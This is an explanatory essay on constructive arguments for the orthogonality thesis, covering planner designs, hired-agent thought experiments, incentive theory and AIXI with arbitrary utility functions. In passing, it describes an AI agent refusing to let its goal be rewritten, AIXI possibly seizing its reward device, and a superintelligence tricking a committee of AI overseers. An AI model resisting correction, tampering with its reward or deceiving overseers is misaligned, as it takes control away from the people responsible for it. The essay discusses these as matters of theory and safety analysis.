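# Can a capable planner be given any goal? Constructive arguments for the orthogonality thesis

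## What a construction has to show

The orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents anywhere on the plane. His deliberately pointless examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as the future has room for. If the thesis is true, an AI whose only goal was one of these could be as intelligent as any other AI.

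Some defenders of the thesis start from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Others argue by construction, the way a mathematician shows that a number with some property exists by writing one down. They take a procedure that plans well, attach an arbitrary goal, and present the resulting agent. The advantage is that they don't first have to settle whether Hume was right. But an example proves only that agents like it are possible, and the agents that are easiest to write down may need more computing power than any physical machine could supply.

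Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he contrasts with richer notions of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather face agony on a Tuesday than a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because the man could still be superb at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays, which is the kind of skill he means by intelligence. Bostrom treats objective moral facts the same way. Even if they would motivate every fully rational agent, an agent might plan brilliantly but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires.

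### Objective, world model, planner

A simple planning agent has three parts. The objective is the agent's rule for scoring outcomes, and it is called a utility function when it gives each outcome a number. The world model predicts what follows from the agent's actions. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcomes score high under the objective. Together they yield a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

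Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set such an agent out as a few typed lines of code in a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. For each action *a*, the code multiplies the utility U of every outcome *o* by the probability P that *a* leads to *o*, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summing over all outcomes *o*

The code then returns the action with the largest expected utility. In Yudkowsky's example, a sister has pneumonia, and the utility is 1 if she survives and 0 if she dies. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so these are also the expected utilities of the two actions, and the code chooses penicillin. Here U is the objective, P is the world model, and the instruction to take the action with the largest expected utility is the planner. Penicillin is not part of U and affects the choice only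 through P. If the two survival probabilities were swapped, the same code with the same objective would withhold it. Giving penicillin is therefore an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it serves another goal.

### Clips and trees

Constructive arguments rely on the opposite change, varying the objective while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose an agent acts in two steps. At each step it can make paperclips, plant trees or improve its tools. Its world model covers four plans.

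| Plan | Clips | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Make clips, then make clips | 20 | 0 |
| Plant trees, then plant trees | 0 | 20 |
| Improve tools, then make clips | 30 | 0 |
| Improve tools, then plant trees | 0 | 30 |

M(*p*) is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan *p*. The planner is a single line that returns the plan with the highest U(M(*p*)). The plans score 20, 0, 30 and 0 if U counts clips, and 0, 20, 0 and 30 if it counts trees. Both agents use the same planner and world model, and both take the same first step, which is to improve their tools.

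Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an AI alignment wiki entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, argues that a good enough planner would do research to make more paperclips even if it had no curiosity. The entry is answering a common worry that such an agent would neglect research and fall behind agents that love knowledge. It replies that anyone who raises this worry is claiming to know a better policy for producing paperclips than the agent does, and a good enough planner would know that policy too. In the table, the predicted outcomes already include the value of better tools, so the objective needs no separate term for it. Bostrom lists better cognition and better technology among the instrumental goals that a wide range of final goals would support. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone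 Dies*, makes the same point with factories, which help an agent whether it wants digits of pi, a universe full of diamond, or a well-guarded reward button.

An agent does not always choose to work on its tools, though. An agent whose objective is to finish with exactly twenty clips makes clips twice and leaves its tools alone. If the world model predicted that the new tools would break on first use, the clip agent and the tree agent would both ignore them.

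So small an example supports only a limited conclusion. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the thesis is trivially true for any AI whose programmers supply its utility function as a separate part, because they could substitute another function. But he points out that many designs have no such part, among them neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings. The example also requires almost no search, since its four plans fit in a table. With three actions available at each of twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences to compare, and Yudkowsky warned that his scheme is not an efficient way to compute decisions in the real world. The clips and trees example shows that a planner can be neutral between goals when search takes almost no computation. The harder cases are those where search takes so much computation that the agent has to use shortcuts,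 because a shortcut that suits one goal may not suit another.

### Measuring competence

Thirty clips and thirty trees are measured in different units, so we cannot use raw scores to judge whether the clip agent is as able as the tree agent. Instead, we can compare each agent's score with the best attainable under its own objective. A clip agent that makes clips twice gets 20 out of a possible 30, or two thirds. A tree agent that plants twice also gets two thirds of its maximum, so in that sense the two are equally competent.

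A precise version, for goals that an agent either reaches or fails to reach, comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal in a stated set,

P(the agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy reaches the goal)

If the best policy reaches some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to contain a separate world model. But the paper's main theorem shows that, in a finite, fully observed environment with fixed dynamics, the environment's transition probabilities can be estimated from any policy that meets the bound for sequences of two or more sub-goals. The guaranteed accuracy of the estimate improves as the failure rate falls or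 the sequences lengthen. An agent's behaviour may therefore contain the information in a world model even if nobody designed the agent in three parts.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that a single failure rate for all goals is too coarse, because a few bad transitions can determine that rate even for an agent that does well almost everywhere. This is a fair objection for general-purpose agents, but it matters little here because the orthogonality thesis needs each agent to be good at only one goal. A more important problem is that the best policy in the formula may be one that no real computer could find in time. To judge whether a goal makes an agent less efficient, one has to compare the agent with the best that could be achieved with the same time, materials and computing.

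### One agent for each goal

The thesis is an existence claim: for every goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it well. Different goals may require quite different machines. Arbital states that the claim covers the whole space of designs, and that particular architectures may fall short of it. Its example is a computable variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward maximizer. The variant can care only about direct functions of its sensory data. A counterexample to the thesis would have to be a goal that no design could pursue well.

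A construction is usually a single design with a slot for the objective. If the design works for every objective, the thesis follows. But the thesis doesn't require one design to work for all of them. If this one fails for some objective, the thesis may still be true, because another design might succeed.

Showing that an agent could exist also doesn't show that it would be easy to build or likely to appear. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that readers slide from thinking unfriendly AI is possible to thinking it is likely, and then to thinking that intelligence carries no information about goals. The post reads Bostrom's and Armstrong's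 arguments as supporting only the possibility. A construction can't support more than that either, since one example doesn't show how common such agents will be.

The same distinction weakens some criticism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, on the ground that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if this is true of every mind that evolution has produced, a possible agent need not be a product of evolution.

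### Three claims of rising strength

"Possible" can mean several things, and a construction that establishes one of them may leave the others open.

- The in-principle claim: for each goal there is a well-defined procedure that pursues it competently, with no limit on memory or computing time.
- The hardware claim: such an agent could run on a physical machine in a universe like ours.
- The efficiency claim: the agent would also lose nothing by having that goal, so that with equal resources it would be as competent as agents with other goals.

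Armstrong separates existence in theory from existence in our world in much this way, and then asks whether people could build the agent. That question is partly about engineers and their methods, so it does not belong on the same scale as the first two. People might build a wasteful paperclip maker and never find the efficient one.

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for every tractable goal there is some possible agent that pursues it effectively. This is the in-principle claim if computing is unlimited, and the hardware claim if the agent has to run on real machines. In the strong form, which is the efficiency claim, the agent's only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal, just as it would be for a planner paid to do the job. The agent need not be twisted or inefficient, or have a blind spot that keeps it from noticing how pointless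 paperclips are.

In the comments beneath the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" covered a dumb search run on an enormous computer or required efficiency. The only robust argument he could see was that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, and he noted that this does not establish anything about efficiency. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which that ratio approaches 1 as the systems grow more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even if the bar dropped to 50% efficiency, though at that level he would at least say "very likely".

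A handicap of a few per cent may not matter much. Christiano sketched a race between two projects whose productivity varies randomly, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, and found that a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning. He was more concerned that people who argue loosely will say a method is 10% as effective as its rival when it is actually 0.0001% as effective.

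A more recent criticism also concerns efficiency. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, concedes that pure reason cannot compel a mind to adopt any goal. It argues instead that among agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals involve intelligence and the expansion of their world models have a Darwinian advantage. One possible answer is that an agent that wants only paperclips or trees will still improve its tools as far as doing so serves that goal. But this assumes that the agent can work out which improvements are worthwhile without much computation. If valuing knowledge for its own sake lets an agent skip computation that a paperclip maker would have to do, the criticism counts against the strong form of the thesis but not the weak one.

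### Goals the thesis leaves out

No defender of the thesis claims that it covers every goal. Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One exception is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient may start out clever, but it will not stay clever for long, and it is hard to see how it became clever. Bostrom gives the similar example of a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. Armstrong also excludes goals too complex to store or check, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. Bostrom adds that a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives. Armstrong says little about agents of low intelligence, because anyone can make an agent stupider. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any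 final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to their own intelligence.

Arbital excludes intractable goals. Its example is an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. Such a hash function scrambles its input into a short string of bits, and nobody knows a practical way to pick an input that yields a chosen string. No agent could make headway with this goal, so failing at it doesn't show a defect in the agent. Arbital also excludes goals that specify how the agent must reason as well as what it must achieve, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

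The two sources disagree about self-contradictory goals. Arbital rules out goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong thinks an agent can have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic, and would pursue that one by trying to prove classical logic inconsistent. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Armstrong is right that an agent can hold and pursue an impossible goal, but every policy has zero chance of achieving it, so the measure of competence can't distinguish a brilliant agent from an object that does nothing.

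Excluding goals can also make the thesis too easy to defend. One commenter on the Arbital entry raised circular preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders he had spoken to said that these do not count as goals. He replied that if they exclude whatever powerful agents turn out to be unable to want, the thesis becomes a tautology. Arbital has a rule that prevents the worst of this. A goal may count as intractable only because it is difficult to find external actions that achieve external ends. An agent might instead have special trouble continuing to pursue its goal, or designing successors that share it, whenever that goal was something other than kindness to all sapient life. That trouble would count as evidence against the thesis.

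## The hired agent: a thought experiment

The simplest constructive argument for the thesis needs no mathematics and starts with agents that don't care about paperclips. In Arbital's version, an alien comes to Earth and credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for plans that yield more. They would also keep producing food, because starving workers make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that if humans can solve this problem for money, there can also be an agent that solves it because it wants paperclips.

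*Orthogonality*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the argument with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop because cubes are boring, unless another job would also feed the family. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine another mind in which the same calculations are "hooked right into the action system". That mind won't stop out of boredom either, because its actions never depended on what is fun or meaningful.

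### Threats, wages and a one-day contract

Armstrong replaces the money with a gun. People at gunpoint will do almost anything, and they will carefully carry out tasks they would never have chosen. Their final goal is not to get shot, and whatever the gunman orders becomes an instrumental goal, but their intelligence stays the same. Armstrong thinks people's instrumental goals vary far more than their final goals. His examples include walking dogs, solving equations and putting sharks into tanks. If an AI could have any of these as a final goal, the range of possible final goals would be much wider than the range found in people.

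He then puts the gunman and the victim into one program. One part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above all else. The other part, which can be quite simple, checks progress towards some goal G and punishes or erases the AI if it makes too little. In a variant modelled on a company and its employee, an internal reward replaces wages.

The whole program pursues G, although no part of it has to want G for its own sake. It still has the goal under Armstrong's informal definition, which requires only that an agent achieve similar outcomes from very different starting positions. This will be less convincing to readers who think an agent must care about its final goal. Armstrong adds that a worker resembling a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages with Stockholm syndrome do, and the program would no longer need the gunman. But that is a guess about human psychology,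 and his construction is supposed to work for AIs that are nothing like humans.

Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that loves human beings but will pursue goal G for a day in return for something good enough afterwards. Its makers let it work through the day, then switch it off without giving it what they promised. The next day they start a fresh copy and make the same offer. The AI's actions during the day depend only on its program and its inputs, so switching it off at midnight can't change them. Anyone who thinks the trick must fail therefore has to believe that a program could do the day's work if it stayed on afterwards, but that no program could do the same work and then be switched off.

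The inference is sound, but the trick works only if the AI believes the promise, and a superintelligence might work out that its makers are going to cheat. Armstrong admits that whether such tricks work depends on the details. Another of his proposals involves no cheating. An AI whose goals all concern a fictional world, such as a computer game, could give advice about the real world in exchange for changes to the game, which its owners can make. He also imagines a committee of human-level AIs, devoted to G, that oversees a superintelligence and checks everything it does. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is so much more capable than its overseers that it can trick or seduce any group of them.

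*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against the overly strong claim that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals. The objection is fair if the question is which goals are likely. To prove the thesis itself, it would be enough to show that, for each goal, at least one trick works, but a list of tricks that might work doesn't show this.

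### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's argument is more ambitious than Armstrong's because its agent has no old motives, whereas Armstrong's programs keep the worker's old motives and put the worker under pressure. For an objective U, Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows.

1. Some capable agent could find plans that score high under U if someone paid it enough to do so.
2. The search that finds these plans does not use the agent's reason for wanting a high score.
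3. So another agent could run the same search with U as its final goal, and act on the result.
4. That agent would do at least as well under U as the hired agent.

Few people will dispute step 1 for goals that a clever person could make progress on. The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that the search makes no use of the reason. This was clearly true in the clips and trees example, but it is less obvious for an agent that has to limit how much it thinks. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Christiano raised the possibility that no mind can contain very large computations that are mostly independent of its goals.

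Arbital defends the claim with Hume's distinction between facts and values. How many clips a plan would yield and which plan would yield the most are questions of fact, so someone who loves clips and someone who hates them should reach the same answers from the same evidence. But Arbital concedes that this argument is not quite enough. An efficient agent also has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing power on, and these choices seem to need some ranking of what matters. A hired agent might get part of that ranking from motives unrelated to the job.

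### What the hired agent brings to the job

A commenter on Arbital asks whether a paperclip maximizer that learned that a static charge can hold papers together might take liberties with what counts as a paperclip. Suppose an engineer working for the alien makes the same discovery. She can settle the question by finding out what the alien will pay for. An agent that simply wants clips has no customer, so its objective has to specify what counts as a paperclip. Its objective could instead be to make whatever the alien would have paid for, but then it needs the engineer's knowledge of the alien. In both cases the agent can search as well as the engineer does, but someone has to put into U what she learned from dealing with a customer.

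Curiosity is harder to replace. A good enough planner would do research whenever it led to more clips, but a human engineer doesn't calculate the value of every experiment. She follows her interests, which takes almost no thought, and now and then she finds a useful alloy that nobody was looking for. If the new agent has her curiosity, it keeps her ability but wants something besides clips; if not, it has to reason its way from clips to experiments, which may take longer. Armstrong's threatened worker avoids this problem because it keeps all its motives.

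Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies that competent agents reason from distant goals all the time. An agent that wants to make clips on a vast scale needs matter, so it builds interstellar probes to explore the universe. Some twenty steps later, it is laying rails for a cart of titanium. By then it can mostly think about rails and ignore what the titanium is for. An agent that wanted only to hoard resources would do almost all of the same thinking. The clip agent just has one further goal, which is to turn the resources into clips.

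The entry allows that some goals may take more computation to keep track of. An agent working for a flourishing future might have to check that none of its own computations were sentient, and Arbital supposes that such checks could increase the computation it needs by 5%. The agent would accept the increase, because subagents that needed less computation but never gave back the resources they gathered would be no use to it.

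This is a good reply to the idea that a long chain of subgoals is itself a handicap. It is weaker as a reply about curiosity, because the 5% is a supposition and the supporting example comes from chess. Arbital points out that the best chess programs look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, rather than balancing competing urges to protect the queen or control the centre. But a chess program is given all the rules and can try out millions of continuations. Nobody can search the possible results of a research programme like that, so a crude interest in anything surprising might be more useful there than in chess.

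The hired agent's other motives also limit what it will do to make clips. A woman who makes clips to support her family won't melt down the family car for wire. Instrumental goals have limits like this, and Arbital's example includes them, since the clip agent seeks control of matter only in ways that still let it make clips. If making clips becomes the final goal, the limits set by the family disappear and the agent melts down the car. Losing those limits doesn't make the agent less competent under U, and may be one reason it outperforms the hired worker. But it means we can't judge how an agent with some final goal would behave by watching how sensibly people do the same task for money.

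### Keeping a goal without pay

A hired agent may think clips are pointless, but it can still approve of its work because it has good uses for a million dollars. An agent that wants only clips has no such justification. One commenter on Arbital objected that the argument seems to be about how hard it is to accomplish different goals, when the question is how hard it is to hold them. If intelligent agents tended to abandon goals they found pointless, a paid agent might make clips more intelligently than any unpaid agent could. The argument would then fail even if the search never used the reason for wanting clips.

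A commenter on the 2012 draft of Armstrong's paper suggested how this might happen. An agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that ability might lead every agent that has it to the same goal. Philosophers tend to dislike arbitrariness, and the ultimate philosopher might decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Armstrong answered that nobody knows enough about philosophy to rule this out or to call it likely. He was trying to show only that it was very unlikely, but the commenter still thought it was more likely than that.

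Someone else in the thread asked how an agent could better achieve the goal it already has by making its goals less arbitrary. It is hard to see how this would help an agent that has a precise goal and knows what it is. The commenter replied that humans don't have precise, known goals, and that evolution may almost always produce agents like us, who could get real goals only by philosophizing. But a clip agent need not have evolved, and its designers could give it a precise goal from the start.

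Arbital argues that such an agent would try to keep its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and doesn't want them to happen. Likewise, a clip agent would refuse to rewrite itself to care about sapient life, because it would foresee fewer clips. A commenter replied that this shows only that agents will try to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. That seems right, since we can't infer from Gandhi's refusal how clever he could become without changing his mind.

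A more radical objection is that anyone who understands what is right must be moved by it. Then an accurate world model would push the agent towards some actions, and the search could not be neutral between goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that a cube-making AI could ace a written exam on ethics and still choose whichever action produces the most cubes. A defender of the objection could say that such an AI doesn't truly understand ethics. But as Arbital points out, this doesn't matter if the AI can predict what people will say about right and wrong and has no trouble building a structure around a star to collect its energy. The objection threatens the thesis only if the missing understanding would make the AI worse at something other than being moral.

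### Agents that refuse at any price

Some people would refuse to help build a torture machine for any fee. If every highly intelligent agent refused to work towards some goal, nobody could hire one to pursue it, and the argument would not apply to that goal. Human history gives little reason to expect such universal refusal. Armstrong's examples of paid work include designing weapons and organising the logistics of genocides. But humans may not be intelligent enough for their record to show what highly intelligent agents would refuse to do.

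Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being that tells a human society to design an efficient algorithm with goal G. The being promises great benefits if the society succeeds and threatens destruction if it fails. It also promises that nobody will ever use the algorithm, so even scrupulous people have no moral objection to designing it. The society has a million years, huge resources and all the knowledge of AI it could want. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that there is some G for which this society must fail.

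A commenter on the version of the paper that Armstrong posted online in 2013 pointed out that the being combines a threat with an offer, which could matter a lot to some agents. For instance, an agent might have a policy of never giving in to threats but happily accept a fair offer. Armstrong could easily fix this by dropping the threat, and he needs only one society to agree to the terms.

The story separates being unwilling from being unable. But it can't show that the society would succeed, and Armstrong doesn't claim it does. He says the society's failure would follow from the claim that no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist, and that the story only illustrates how strong that claim is. Someone who already accepts the claim will expect the society to fail, just as it would fail to find the largest prime number after a million years of looking.

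### When the pay covers only part of the job

Even willing workers may not deliver what their employer wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead. If a factory pays by the piece, its workers may make more items of lower quality.

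Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between making clips and improving their quality. She makes ten clips in each hour of production, and each hour spent on quality raises the share of clips that grip paper by a tenth. If she spends *q* hours on production, then

usable clips = 10*q* × (10 − *q*)/10 = *q*(10 − *q*)

The best division is five hours on production and five on quality, which gives 50 clips, of which 25 work. But suppose her employer can only count clips, and pays a dollar for each. She then earns 10*q* dollars, so every hour she moves to quality costs her ten dollars. If money is all she cares about, she spends all ten hours on production and hands over 100 clips, none of which work.

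Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general result. In their model, how much the worker minds working depends only on her total effort, and her pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α times a measure of one part of the job. The job is worth nothing to the employer if she puts no effort into the other part. If α is positive, she puts all her effort into the measured part. The best contract of this kind therefore pays only the fixed sum, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

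A fixed wage works in the model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't dislike all work. Up to some number of hours, the worker needs no incentive and is willing to divide her time as the employer prefers. If the clip maker is content to work for ten hours, her employer can get 25 usable clips by paying a fixed wage and asking her to split the hours evenly.

What a paid agent delivers depends on what the payer can measure as well as on what the agent knows. Yudkowsky's alien gets the best result only if it pays for exactly what U scores. An agent that wants usable clips for their own sake cares about quality directly, so it will divide its hours evenly with nobody checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about employers and workers, who can reach the best outcome without any incentive pay if they share an objective. This is why the argument concludes that an agent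 with U as its final goal would do at least as well as the hired agent, which may know how to make good clips but have no reason to make them.

In Armstrong's fused programs, the part that acts as the gunman or the employer still has to measure progress, so Armstrong claims only that the company version could have any goal its employer part can measure. If that part counts clips, the worker part will make useless ones. Giving an agent the goal directly doesn't help either if the engineer only knows how to write an objective that counts clips. The agent would be fully competent at pursuing that objective, but the engineer had a different one in mind.

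### The bookkeeper and 2 + 2 = 5

An argument that works for almost any goal may also support false conclusions. Arbital considers the objection that similar reasoning would show that there are capable minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. It concedes that the objection applies to one popular argument, that the space of possible minds is so vast that some mind in it must want paperclips. To a sceptic, this argument makes agents that want paperclips no more credible than agents that are bad at arithmetic. A commenter on the entry compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers.

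The objection can also be made about hired agents. Someone could pay a bookkeeper to act as if 2 + 2 = 5. If paying an agent for clips shows that an equally capable agent could want clips, then paying the bookkeeper might seem to show that an equally capable agent could believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

But the bookkeeper writes 5 in the ledger wherever 4 belongs, and to keep the business running she counts the real stock privately and gets 4. Her search for good plans uses the correct sum. An agent that really believed 2 + 2 = 5 would buy two spools of wire, add them to the two it had, and schedule work for five machines. The argument fails here because the search uses arithmetic to predict what will happen, and uses the objective to score the predictions and decide which of them are worth making. Changing the objective therefore doesn't have to make any prediction false.

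Arbital gives a similar reply. A designer can vary a mind's preferences without changing its predictions, because those preferences are not among the physical facts the mind has to predict. Designs that accept any utility function already exist on paper, but there is no obvious design that works well and lets the designer choose what 2 + 2 equals. Beliefs and preferences also respond differently to evidence. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to check a sensor and change its mind. A clip agent has no reason to make its desire for clips depend on a sensor reading, because it wouldn't expect that to produce more clips.

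The true counterpart of the paid bookkeeper is an agent whose final goal is a ledger full of wrong sums. It is good at arithmetic, and would need to be to avoid attracting auditors.

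## Optimal agents with any utility function: the mathematics

Hired agents have human motives, so it is hard to tell how well they would plan without those motives. Mathematicians can instead define an agent whose only motive is its objective. The definition assumes unlimited computing power, so it can at most support the claim that a capable planner could in principle be given any goal.

Yudkowsky's few lines of code choose a single action, but an agent that acts many times has to choose each action with the later ones in mind. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with an agent that knows exactly how its environment will respond. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. If its actions, observations and lifetime are all finite, it has only finitely many ways to behave, and it could work out the total reward for each and pick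 the one with the largest total. Hutter uses the total because an agent that cared only about its next reward would play chess very badly. He considers the problem trivial when the environment is completely known.

### AIXI in one line

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its action in cycle *k* like this:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

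The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. The parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum includes only programs *q* for which U(*q*, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be running the agent's environment, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given *q* and the agent's actions, U prints observations and rewards. A program counts only if its output matches both what the agent has seen so far and the future under consideration. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight, which favors simple explanations. AIXI learns by dropping programs that its observations contradict.

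The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max takes the best action available at that point. The Σ and max operators alternate because the agent sees each observation before it chooses its next action.

### Two programs and two goals

Suppose only two programs are possible, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. Under the shorter program, action L shows a 1 and action R shows a 0. The longer program swaps these results.

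| Action | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent that values 1s chooses L, and an agent that values 0s chooses R. They have the same beliefs and make the same calculation. A third agent, which only wants to find out which program is running, has no preference, because it can find out by taking either action.

If the agents live for two cycles, they do better by choosing the second action after seeing the result of the first. An agent that chooses L twice sees a 1 an average of 1.6 times. An agent that starts with L and switches to R if it sees a 0 gets two 1s with probability 0.8 and one 1 with probability 0.2, an average of 1.8. The agent that values 0s can also average 1.8 of them by starting with R and switching to L if it sees a 1.

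In a richer world, the two agents would soon act differently, and so see different things and form different beliefs. The formula guarantees only that they would draw the same conclusions from the same history.

### Changing the objective

AIXI's objective appears only in the square bracket. We can give the agent a different objective by replacing the bracket with u(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ), where u assigns a number to every possible history of actions and observations. The programs then print observations without rewards, and the rest of the formula stays the same. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes agents of this kind and treats AIXI as the special case in which utility comes from reward.

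Armstrong gives AIXI a range of goals without changing its formula, by pairing each measurable goal with a reward signal. In a finite lifetime, this can rank histories the same way as writing a utility function u into the formula, since a device could observe the whole history and give AIXI the value of u as a single reward in the last cycle. But AIXI maximizes reward, so it might seize the device, whereas an agent with u in its formula evaluates the history itself.

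Some designs have no such bracket to replace. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent called AIQI, which works with the total reward over the next several cycles instead of a model of its environment. If its designers changed the objective after training, much of what it had learned would be about the old rewards.

With finitely many actions and observations and a finite life, every u has an optimal policy, because there are only finitely many policies to compare. For agents that may live forever, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous. Continuity means that, for any margin, however small, a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility to within that margin, so the distant future can make only a small difference. For example, u is continuous if it is a sum of rewards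 between 0 and 1 in which each cycle's reward counts half as much as the one before.

In their example of a utility function that fails, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the first cycle in which it takes a certain action. It gets 0.9 if it waits until cycle 10, 0.99 if it waits until cycle 100, and nothing if it waits forever. Whichever cycle it picks, the next would have been better, so no policy is optimal. But this is hardly a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that acts in cycle 100 gets 99% of the upper limit on reward.

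A paperclip maximizer may also fall outside the theorem. If a clip counts the same however late the agent makes it, no finite initial part of a history determines the total. Counting only clips made before a deadline, or giving later clips less weight, would solve this. For an agent that runs forever, the theorem therefore covers any continuous utility function, but not quite every goal that someone can describe.

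Designers also have to decide what to do about histories that stop. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop printing observations, and no algorithm can remove all of them in advance. The usual view is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter think it is as natural to say that the program makes no further predictions. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the history stops before the agent receives it. The first cycle's reward counts for 1/2, the second's for 1/4, and so on. If a dead agent gets nothing more, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3.

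Now suppose the agent treats a stop as ignorance about later rewards and assumes they would have been the lowest possible. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The two agents choose differently because they value unfinished histories differently, and neither is the worse planner. A designer therefore has to decide what an unfinished history is worth before the agent has a definite goal.

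### An agent that nobody can run

No computer can run AIXI, however much time and memory it has. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a program could print guesses at the next action that eventually settle on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when they have. AIXI therefore isn't yet the well-defined procedure that the in-principle claim requires.

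*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if later rewards count for less and less, a computable policy can get within any chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward. The policy copies AIXI for enough initial cycles and then does anything at all. The copied actions would fit in a finite table, so a computer could look them up. The same argument works for any continuous utility function, so each one has a computable policy that is almost as good as the ideal one.

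This result proves that the table exists but gives no way to fill it in, which is strange for an argument by construction. The table would also need more than ten billion billion entries even for an agent with ten possible observations per cycle and a life of only twenty cycles.

The choice of objective slightly affects how a computer could approximate these agents. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some utility functions an algorithm can approach the ideal agent's expected utility with estimates that only rise. If the agent earns penalties instead of rewards, the estimates typically fall toward it from above. But the known method for approximating AIXI in the limit works in both cases, so neither kind of goal has an advantage that matters here.

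*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out a larger omission. AIXI's ideal policy ignores the agent's own computation, and therefore also the work an agent can avoid by reusing earlier results, which is central to the efficiency claim. Christiano raised the possibility that an agent with an odd goal would need more computation, and AIXI can't settle this because it leaves computation out.

### Measuring intelligence when goals differ

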